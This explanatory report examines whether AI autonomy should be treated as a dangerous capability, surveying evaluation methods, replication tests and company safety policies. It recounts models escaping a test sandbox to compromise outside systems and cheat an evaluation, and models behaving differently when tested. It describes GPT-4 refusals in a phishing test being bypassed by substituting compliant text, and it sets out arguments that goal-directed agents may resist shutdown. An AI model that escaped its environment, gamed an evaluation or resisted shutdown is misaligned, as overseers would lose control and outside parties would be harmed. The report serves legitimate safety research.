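# Whether autonomy should count as a dangerous capability in AI evaluation

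## What a dangerous capability is, and what autonomy means

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could enable severe harm, and that evaluators therefore test for and tie to safeguards. The companies that build advanced models run these tests, and so do some governments. Most evaluators would include abilities that could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They disagree about autonomy, meaning action over many steps without human direction. Some of that disagreement concerns evidence, but a good deal of it comes from people using "autonomy" to mean several different things.

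Whether autonomy should count as a dangerous capability hardly mattered while AI models only answered questions, but it matters for agents. An agent is an AI model that developers connect to tools (such as a web browser, a command line or an email account) and run in a loop, so that it takes an action, receives the result and takes another. An agent with the password to a server can wipe the server directly, while a chatbot can only give someone bad advice about it.

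### How an evaluation works

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers routinely test models for dangerous capabilities when deciding whether to train and release them. Developers now broadly follow this practice. A few such tests already existed. ARC Evals, the team that later became the nonprofit METR, had checked GPT-4 and Claude before release for the ability to spread on their own. The paper defined "extreme" harm as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or disruption of the political order on a comparable scale.

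An evaluation starts from a threat model, which is a plausible route from the AI model to a harm, such as someone without laboratory training using the model to make a dangerous virus. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it eases a constraint that had kept a particular actor from causing a particular harm. The evaluator therefore has to identify what constrains the novice. If it is a lack of know-how, the natural test is a trial in which some novices get the model and others get only the internet.

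The choice of test matters because a written test can make a model look much more dangerous than a laboratory trial does. CSIS describes one study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus. In a separate trial, 153 people worked in a laboratory, and mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed the multi-stage work.

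A capability threshold is a stated level of a capability at which the developer's policy requires added safeguards or a halt. Developers set it in advance so that nobody has to argue about where the line is just before a launch. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer may have to guard the model's weights (the files that make up the model) against theft, block certain uses, delay the release or stop training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

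A threshold concerns the most a model can do, so evaluators try to draw out its full ability by giving it tools, varying the prompts, or testing a version without its trained refusals. But Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that the worst behavior a test uncovers is a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and that some models now recognize tests and behave differently in them. They conclude that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, which is why developers so often report that they could not rule one out.

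### Why the list matters

A developer tests for the capabilities on its list of dangerous capabilities at each major release, and the results can delay the release. It doesn't have to test for capabilities that aren't on the list, and nobody has to act if one of them produces a worrying result.

OpenAI's policy treats long-range autonomy differently from the capabilities it tracks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning an AI system speeding up AI research, including the building of its own successors. OpenAI uses "long-range autonomy" to mean the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for severe harm. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) put it among the "Research Categories", areas that could pose risks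 of severe harm but did not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities in cybersecurity, one of the tracked areas, in its upcoming model Astra. Under the 2025 framework, a tracked capability at the "Critical" level requires safeguards even while the model is in development. The framework would not have required these safeguards for an equally striking result on long-range autonomy.

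A longer list of dangerous capabilities is not necessarily better, because each entry takes time to test and can delay a product, and a list that included every useful skill would flag every good model. Shevlane and colleagues left out generally useful abilities, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, while admitting that these could matter to the harms they had in mind. Much of the argument about autonomy is about whether it is a dangerous capability, like skill at hacking, or a generally useful one, like being able to read.

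Their list of nine dangerous capabilities does not include autonomy, though three entries come close: long-horizon planning, AI development and self-proliferation. Self-proliferation covers breaking out of a local environment, earning money and renting computers to run more AI systems. In a separate passage, they discussed agency, by which they mainly meant how goal-directed a system is. They wrote that whether a model can pursue goals effectively is a question of capability, while whether it is more goal-directed than its developer intended is a question for alignment, the study of whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend.

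### Capability, propensity and permission

That split reflects the wider point that a model's abilities alone do not determine whether it does harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) named three conditions for loss of control, which is when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. The system must have sufficient capabilities, it must tend to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so.

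Capability is what a model is able to do, propensity is what it tends to do, and permission is the tools, access and freedom from approval that people give it. Evaluators measure a capability by instructing the model to do a task and removing obstacles. They measure a propensity by giving the model an opportunity to do something without instructing it to, and observing whether it does. They can usually determine permission without an experiment, by looking up which accounts the agent has and which commands need approval.

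Developers have put most of their effort into capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers a mathematical model for measuring propensities, defined as systematic tendencies in a model's behavior, and reports that measuring them alongside capabilities predicts performance better than measuring capabilities alone. A model can also look safe on one measure and dangerous on the other. CSIS notes that an obedient model can be dangerous because it helps a criminal, while a disobedient one can be too weak to do much damage.

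Some writers use the word "affordances" for what this report calls permission. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines affordances as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to a system. It uses "permissions" more narrowly, for limits on how much of an affordance the system can use. For instance, an agent might have internet access but be allowed only to read pages, not to submit forms. This report counts both the access and the limit as permission. How close a model comes to the ceiling of its capabilities depends partly on both.

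What a system can do and what it is permitted to do are harder to separate in practice than in theory. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Nobody had given them that access, but they had the capability and, evidently, the propensity to take it. Permissions therefore limit a system only to the extent that it cannot, or does not, get around them.

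### Three things called autonomy

The confusion over autonomy is older than today's AI models. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, traced it to two everyday senses of the word. Autonomy can mean self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, or self-directedness, freedom from outside control, as when people speak of an autonomous region. Neither implies the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them. A large team of engineers managed them closely from Earth because failure would have had such serious consequences.

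Self-directedness includes both acting without a person who checks or approves and choosing one's own goals, or at least the means to a goal that someone else has set. Some researchers regard choosing goals as the defining mark of autonomy. The term "autonomy" therefore covers three things: working for a long time without help, choosing one's own goals or means, and acting without oversight. Researchers have measured all three. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) lists studies that graded autonomy by how long a human would need for the tasks, by the level of human oversight, and by how far the system determines its own outputs and actions. Unsurprisingly, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, found no standard way to classify or measure an agent's degree of autonomy.

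One example shows how the three can occur separately. A company might use an agent to maintain its servers by installing updates, restarting crashed programs and freeing disk space when a machine fills up.

At first, the agent proposes each command and waits for an engineer to accept it. The model may well be able to carry out a ten-hour database migration without help. Evaluators would estimate that ability from the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The approval step hides the ability without reducing it. Bradshaw and colleagues call this "under-reliance", and it seems to be common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, concluded that users were giving agents less latitude than the models could handle.

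Later, the engineers write a list of jobs at six in the evening, switch off the approvals and go home. The model and its skills are the same, and the goals are still the engineers' own, but no one oversees the work until morning. A poor agent that gets stuck on the first job is as unsupervised as a good one that finishes them all, so freedom from oversight is not evidence of skill. Bradshaw and colleagues call giving a weak system this much freedom "over-trust".

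Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, are more likely to let it act without their approval. By default, a person approves each action. Anthropic found that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. So users who stop approving each action may still be overseeing the agent and ready to stop it, whereas nobody is watching in the overnight case.

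A job isn't dangerous just because no human is involved. Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million agent actions for autonomy and for risk, each on a scale of 1 to 10. Automated checks of system health, which make up much of a server agent's work at night, averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. But Claude rated each action separately, so the ratings would miss harm that builds up over many steps that each look harmless.

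**Free to set its own tasks.** Finally, the engineers replace the list with a standing instruction to keep the servers healthy. The agent now has to decide whether anything needs doing. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes this problem from carrying out an assigned task. If a disk is filling up, the agent might delete old backups, buy more storage, move a database, or leave the disk alone until Monday. It chooses its goals only in a modest sense, since the overall purpose still comes from people. The engineers could also keep complete oversight by letting the agent pick its tasks but insisting on approving every one. Ferreira's definitions also separate choice of goals from oversight, because whether an agent counts as autonomous depends on whether anyone holds a revocable authority over what it does, not on where its goals came from.

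If the agent rewrites the firewall rules, the command in the log is the same in each of these arrangements, but the act can mean different things. It may be a sensible use of a permission if the agent was free to set its own tasks. But if the agent was working through the overnight list, and the list said only "install updates", it has taken on a job that nobody gave it, and the engineers have learned something about its propensity.

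Definitions of autonomy vary in the current literature. Bengio and colleagues list the capacity to act autonomously among the capabilities relevant to loss of control, which makes it something to test in the model. Anthropic holds that autonomy is "not a fixed property of a model" and arises from the model, the user and the product together. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. By that definition, the server agent became more autonomous when the engineers switched off the approvals, even though tests of the model before and after would have found no change.

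People who accept these distinctions still give four different answers on whether autonomy belongs on the list of dangerous capabilities. Some consider the ability to act at length without direction dangerous in itself, because a system with that ability could cause severe harm or escape human control without anyone directing it. Others would list only AI self-improvement, where they see a definite route to severe harm, and keep studying general autonomy. A third group thinks autonomy matters because it makes other capabilities more dangerous. For example, a model that is good at hacking is more dangerous if it can carry out the whole attack by itself. A fourth group, including Feng and colleagues, sees autonomy as a permission that developers and users grant, and would therefore govern that permission rather than the model's skill.

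## The view that autonomy is dangerous in its own right

Some researchers think evaluators should test models for autonomy just as they test them for help with biological weapons. By autonomy they mostly mean a model's ability to carry out a long piece of work from start to finish without direction. This view shaped some of the earliest dangerous-capability tests, and three large developers wrote it into their safety policies in 2023 and 2024. All three have since replaced those versions.

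### The argument

Large harmful projects need people. A ransomware gang has to find victims, break into their systems, negotiate and launder the payments, and every member can make mistakes, demand a bigger share or go to the police. Money only partly solves these problems, because the gang can still run only as many attacks as its competent and willing members can handle.

An AI model that only gives advice leaves most of this limit in place, since people still have to do the work. METR (2024) therefore aimed its example protocol for testing autonomy at systems that can complete substantial harmful tasks "end-to-end on their own without humans being the bottleneck". Such a system may still hire or manipulate people, but it can look for someone else if one of them backs out.

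While an AI system runs on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off. That becomes much harder if the system can pay for its own computing power elsewhere. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) calls this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has it to the extent that it can make money, buy computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and try another approach when one fails. Shutting down one copy would leave the others running. The definition doesn't require the system to break out of its developer's computers, because someone could leak or steal it.

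The possible harms are also hard to list in advance. Evaluators normally test domains such as biology and hacking separately, which works if the model they test is the model that later acts. But thousands or millions of copies running for years might fine-tune themselves, write better tools or train a successor. Kinniment and colleagues note that the copies could work specifically on a skill such as designing biological weapons, so a low score on today's biology test would be poor evidence of what they could do later. That many copies could also do serious harm with crude methods, such as blackmail or paying people to commit crimes. Evaluators should therefore test whether a system can replicate and adapt, because their other tests would be much less informative about a system that could.

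These premises concern more than one ability. A model that can do a week of programming unaided removes some of the need for people, but it may not be able to open accounts, rent machines and keep its copies running while someone tries to stop them. Only a system that can do those things would be hard to recall. The argument is therefore much stronger for self-replication than for long unsupervised work, though evaluators have often tested the more general ability as an early warning of self-replication.

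### The 2023 tests

ARC Evals found in its early checks of GPT-4 and Claude that the models could not gain resources autonomously and evade human oversight, but they could do several of the things this requires, such as getting people to do things for them.

Kinniment and colleagues then published a fuller set of tests. They built four agents, three from versions of GPT-4 and one from Claude, and gave each agent 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a file system. One of the hardest was to trick a particular student into giving up a university login; the student had agreed to take part. The researchers chose tasks easier than replicating in the real world, so an agent that failed most of them was very unlikely to be able to replicate.

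The agents succeeded in 9 of the 48 runs. These successes were all on four tasks: finding the password, making a phone call through an online service, listing the BBC's most-read articles and looking up an election figure on Wikipedia. The best agent completed all four. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included creating a Bitcoin wallet and installing an open language model on a rented server.

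One GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions in its phishing attempt. It researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the student, and wrote a plausible email based on that research. It then built an unconvincing copy of the login page and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting site. The Claude agent did no better when the researchers asked it to make sure its own control program would always restart after a crash. It issued a command that would have killed the program if the real one had been on that machine.

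In these tests, the researchers tried to measure the model's ability separately from its willingness. GPT-4 refused ten times during the phishing run. Each time, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue, which was usually enough to get it to proceed.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from being able to replicate, but that the tests could not rule out this ability in the next generation of models. One of their comparisons suggests that the ability can grow without anyone aiming for it. The released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more of the tasks than an earlier version.

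### METR's example protocol

In March 2024 METR set out a procedure for this kind of testing that a small team could run in about a month for a few million dollars. The team first fine-tunes the model and improves its prompts and tools on a set of practice tasks, until another team could not quickly do much better. It then runs the model on separate test tasks, with a computing budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. Someone reads the failed runs to check that they weren't caused by bugs in the task or the tools. Finally, the team combines the results into a single score.

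To calculate the score, METR sorted its tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 tasks take one to four minutes, and tasks at each level take about four times as long as those one level below. Repairing a Linux server is a level 2 task, and making a phishing site with a plausible login page is level 3. At level 6, where tasks take a person weeks, the model has to find a weakness in a network and write a worm that takes over its machines.

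The team averages the model's success rates within each level and adds the seven averages to get L. The "horizon" in hours is H = 4^L / 60. In one of METR's examples, a model always succeeds at level 0, succeeds 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the time at levels 1 to 4, and always fails at levels 5 and 6. Its L is 3.34, so its horizon is about 1.7 hours.

METR wanted developers to tie safeguards to this score but offered only one figure for them to use. It judged that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer then scaled it up fourfold. METR had no rule it felt able to defend for higher scores, so the protocol could not identify the point at which a model became dangerous.

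Testing models on general computer tasks could also miss dangerous ones. METR gave the example of a model that is extraordinarily persuasive but not very good with computers. METR prioritized general computer tasks because it expected the first dangerous autonomous models to be good at a wide range of things. The evaluation relies heavily on that expectation, because most of the tasks are routine and a high score on them is only indirect evidence that a model could survive on its own.

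### Autonomy in company policies

Anthropic was the first of the three developers to adopt an autonomy threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) named two sources of catastrophic risk, misuse and "autonomy and replication". Anthropic thought the second could lead to catastrophe even if nobody intended harm. It planned to test for this with tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, such as building a fake copy of its own service to steal customers' access keys, or writing a worm that spreads a language-model agent across poorly secured machines. If a model passed at least half the tasks, Anthropic would have to pause training until it had security strong enough to keep criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model.

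Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, on the grounds that a 10% success rate is probably easy to improve. METR instead averaged the attempts. It reasoned that a system operating on its own would have to chain together dozens of routine tasks, and that a system with a 10% success rate on each would complete a chain of twelve only about once in a trillion tries. A model that succeeded one time in ten at everything would probably pass Anthropic's test, but METR's formula would give it a horizon of under three minutes. The policy think tank IAPS also pointed out in *Responsible Scaling* that a pass mark like Anthropic's is hard to translate into a level of risk to society.

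OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, with "Model autonomy" as one of four tracked categories. OpenAI tracked autonomy because it would let people carry out large-scale misuse that adapts to changes and evades attempts to shut it down, and because a model needs it to steal its own weights, improve itself or acquire resources. The category had four levels, and OpenAI's rules depended on the level a model reached with its safeguards in place.

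| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions on explicit instruction | Deployment |
| Medium | Complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, such as a rented server, or do well-specified coding tasks on a small practice codebase | Deployment |
| High | Do open-ended, novel machine-learning work on a real codebase that is a significant step toward self-improvement | Further development, but no deployment |
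| Critical | Survive and replicate in the wild at a profit, or get its own weights out past current security, or do AI research fully autonomously | Neither |

OpenAI's autonomy scale begins with general autonomy, but by the High level it measures skill at AI research, and the Critical level covers both research and replication. A model could reach Critical through its research ability even if it couldn't keep itself running on rented servers for a day. OpenAI separated these abilities in its 2025 framework.

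Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (May 2024) kept closer to the original argument. Its "Autonomy" domain had a single level, for a model that can acquire resources and use them to run and sustain additional copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind expected the risks from such a model to be large and hard to predict, because it could do harm in many ways and a shortage of resources would not limit it. The framework addressed people misusing the model and left AI systems that act against humans of their own accord for a future version.

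None of these thresholds is still in force in its original form. Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework is defunct. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) turned the company's replication threshold into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought abilities at that level called for the stronger safeguards. It had not decided that replication was harmless, and the 2024 policy still mentions systems that earn money to run hard-to-stop copies of themselves.

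Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes autonomy, but only as one part of a broader threshold. In version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, the threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for autonomous operation and subterfuge. The threshold therefore depends on what people permit the model to do as well as on its capabilities.

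### The ethical case against ceding control

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face object to autonomy on ethical grounds that don't depend on self-replication. They use "autonomy" to mean the control that people hand over to a system, which is closer to permission than to ability.

They describe five levels of agent. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a developer wrote. At the third, it decides which tool to use and how, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, a fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it.

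Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from research, marketing and the news, and considered how giving agents more control affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. A model that makes mistakes may choose the wrong tool when it has several, and its errors compound over many steps. Security risks also grow. Developers who control what code an agent can run can stop it from communicating with outsiders, for instance, but an agent that writes its own code can create breaches they never foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues also find that some benefits, such as efficiency, grow with autonomy, but they see no clear benefit in full autonomy and recommend systems that leave people some control.

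The paper's historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. The example supports keeping a human check only when the people checking have independent information, as they did in 1980. Someone who approves an agent's commands one by one often knows only what the agent has reported.

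Mitchell and colleagues give reasons to expect more risk with more autonomy, but they don't measure it, so their claim that risk rises with each level of autonomy is an informed judgment. Their definition of full autonomy is also unclear. In their table of levels, they classify any agent that writes and runs code as fully autonomous, which would include the clumsy agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested in 2023. Elsewhere they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a programming agent confined to a sealed-off machine. Under that second definition, whether an agent is acceptable depends mostly on how well its constraints hold.

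### The case for non-agentic AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) want AI research to move away from agents altogether. They divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the range of actions open to a system (which this report counts as permission), and goal-directedness, meaning that the system prefers some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. They think a system needs all three to escape human control with catastrophic results, so removing any one would prevent most such cases.

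Bengio and colleagues worry most about goals. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running and gains resources, so a capable agent may resist shutdown even though nobody asked it to. Developers can't rely on giving it a harmless goal, because they may describe the goal badly, or the agent may learn a different one that happens to produce the right behavior in training. Bengio and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle because they think the harm could extend to human extinction, though they don't claim to know how likely a catastrophe is.

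Their alternative is a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One component would generate theories to account for the available data. Another would use those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. Since each question has only one correct probability, a fully trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the world. Such a system could also supervise ordinary agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

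Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their research plan. A user could make an agent out of the Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers and feeding the results back in. They would have another copy of the system screen such questions, and they think laws would be necessary too. Evaluators would therefore still need to test non-agentic AI for autonomy, to find out what the model could do once somebody put it in such a loop.

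### Usefulness and bad aims

Autonomy also makes agents useful. An assistant that needs approval for every command saves its user little time. Mitchell and colleagues accept that agents can help more as they need less guidance, but argue that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk. Bengio and colleagues argue that scientific research, one of the most valuable uses of AI, depends more on good predictions than on an AI having goals, since a system that predicts the results of experiments can help people choose which ones to run. Neither argument helps much when a company wants an AI to maintain its servers overnight. A Scientist AI could check the commands used for that work, but something else would have to issue them.

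A better reply is that listing a capability as dangerous doesn't forbid it. Knowledge of viruses is useful too, and developers test for its dangerous uses while continuing to build models that know biology. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it aimed to allow the development of more capable models with suitable precautions, not to prohibit them. This answers the objection if the threshold for these precautions is well above ordinary useful work. Anthropic's first threshold wasn't. It was the ability to do half of a set of computing tasks that each take an expert two to eight hours, and a model that can do that is not far from being a good programming agent.

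A model that could rent servers and fill them with copies of itself will do so only if it is inclined to or someone tells it to. METR's protocol does not assume that the model has bad aims, because a person could steal the weights and use the model for their own. Training the model to refuse would not help much in that case. Anthropic estimated in 2023 that fine-tuning could almost certainly remove such training for less than 1% of the cost of training the model, so it based its threshold on underlying abilities.

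Bengio and colleagues would add that developers can't be sure what aims their models have. Autonomy can be dangerous even when the aim isn't sinister. The OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 used what they found to cheat on an evaluation.

The answer about theft requires the fewest assumptions about AI, but it makes the danger depend on other skills. Someone who steals a model to run ransomware attacks needs it to be good at breaking into computers. If it isn't, its ability to work alone is of little use to the thief. A defender of the view could respond that the system might earn money through legitimate freelance work and acquire the missing skills later, but then the danger comes largely from self-improvement. METR itself suggested in 2024 that AI systems doing AI research on their own might be a greater concern than systems that acquire and maintain their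 own computers.

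## The view that self-improvement should count and general autonomy should not

OpenAI made a similar judgment in April 2025, when it split up the "Model autonomy" category of its 2023 framework. It kept tracking AI self-improvement but moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of research topics. People who take this view think a capability threshold needs a definite route to severe harm and a test based on that route, and that so far only self-improvement has both. They don't claim that long unsupervised work is harmless. They use "autonomy" to mean a model's ability to work without supervision, rather than its permission to do so.

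### The case for singling out self-improvement

Faster AI research would speed up the development of every other AI capability, including the dangerous ones. Anthropic gives this as a reason for focusing on AI research in its policy, since the other threats it lists, such as help with biological weapons, could all develop very quickly. OpenAI worries mainly that new risks, including people losing control of the system itself, could appear faster than people can find and deal with them. For example, if a safety team needs three months to examine a model properly, it can keep up with two new models a year but not with one every month.

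General autonomy doesn't point to any particular harm. An agent that can work for a week without help might spend the week reconciling invoices or attacking a hospital, and an evaluator who knows only how long it can work can't say what to guard against. With self-improvement, the evaluator at least knows to look for faster research.

Self-improvement doesn't require much autonomy. If each researcher at a company directs a few dozen agents, the company's research could speed up a lot while people still choose every project. A test of how long a model can work alone might miss this speedup.

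### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which it based partly on a framework from Meta:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** evaluators have, or can build, tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could include the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
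- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost and with the same kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI described self-improvement as a plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk with possibly severe consequences. By tracking it, the company implied that it is also measurable. OpenAI did not assess long-range autonomy and self-replication against each criterion. It said only that the threat models for both were not yet mature enough and that both might qualify later. The table's verdicts on those two are therefore inferred from OpenAI's definitions.

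| Criterion | AI self-improvement (OpenAI's verdict) | Long-range autonomy (inferred) | Self-replication (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Only with another dangerous skill | Disputed |
| Measurable | Yes, by implication | Partly | Partly |
| Severe | Yes | Yes, by definition | Yes, by definition |
| Net new | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Potentially | Depends on the attack | Yes, if the copies survive |

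Under OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, a model's actions must be enough to carry out a serious threat such as a cyberattack, so the harm depends on another capability, in this case hacking. OpenAI's definition of self-replication, by contrast, excludes any harm that depends on the tracked capabilities, and people disagree about how much harm remains. Both definitions require severe harm, so the severity criterion can't rule out either one.

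In 2021 no attacker could leave a machine to carry out a long, adaptive attack unsupervised, so long-range autonomy is new. Self-replication is less clearly new. Computer worms had been copying themselves between machines for decades, although they couldn't earn money or invent a new method when defenders blocked the old one.

Self-replication seems to meet the last criterion better than self-improvement does. A developer can slow its own research, and OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused internal training when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Nobody can slow down or pause copies running on thousands of strangers' computers. An acceleration in research is hard to undo mainly if the company doesn't notice it in time, or notices but continues because its competitors are doing the same.

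All three are difficult to measure. Evaluators can time how long an agent works alone, but working alone for a long time isn't itself harmful. They can also test whether it can rent a server, though METR found no defensible rule for turning high scores on such tasks into a level of danger. OpenAI's confidence about self-improvement now looks too high. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out that a model had crossed its earlier threshold for AI research required more subjective judgment than it would like. The blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by August, meaning models scored too close to the top to be told apart.

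So OpenAI's division depends heavily on whether self-replication has a believable path to severe harm. Someone who thinks it does could reasonably conclude that it meets the criteria about as well as self-improvement does. OpenAI allows for this, since it plans to start tracking self-replication if the category matures. The case for tracking long-range autonomy is weaker, because the harm in its definition comes from another capability.

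OpenAI may still change this division. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that the company considered its framework unsuited to the systems it was now building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used that framework to designate Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had apparently not published a replacement by early December 2026, so the April 2025 version remains its latest public decision on how to classify autonomy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control among the risks the company assesses, including autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. However, it treats loss of control as a category of harm and does not set a level of autonomy as a threshold for it.

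### The self-improvement thresholds

OpenAI has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it speeds up the company's research as much as hiring "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" for each researcher would have done in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two signs is enough for Critical:

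- a superhuman research-scientist agent, which OpenAI calls the leading indicator; or
- a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. This is the lagging indicator, and OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example.

At High, the framework requires only security controls, which protect the model against theft and tampering. At Critical, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

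Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has one threshold, which the company can meet in two ways. The first is that its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration". For this, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The rate must also be double the fastest it has seen without such contributions over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

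Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two years of progress into one, which squares the yearly gain. Anthropic's worked example starts from a year in which computing power grows 3-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9-fold. At double the rate, the yearly gain is 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold. In general, if a normal year multiplies the total by g, a year at s times the normal rate multiplies it by g^s. The fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold would then mean a yearly gain of 9^5, or about 59,000-fold. The companies measure from different baselines, but Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress is clearly much lower.

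Doubling the rate of progress is also different from doubling researchers' productivity. Someone who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026, after readers pointed out that its earlier wording could mean either.

Meeting Anthropic's threshold doesn't automatically stop development. The company plans to log all critical AI-development activity and have AI search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behavior by employees or models. It also plans ambitious security research, more thorough tests of its models' behavior, and reports that an outside expert reviews. It promises to delay development as needed only in certain circumstances, such as when it has, or will soon have, a model above the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

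The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

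Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company reviewed internal records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. It "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

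This evidence comes from a scale of autonomy, which is odd for a view that sets general autonomy aside. It also doesn't measure the speed of research, since a company could hand a quarter of its research to a model and get the same results at the same pace with fewer people.

OpenAI's figures have the same limitation. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. OpenAI also said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. An intern is presumably less useful than the mid-career engineer described in OpenAI's High threshold, so building one doesn't show that OpenAI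 has crossed that threshold.

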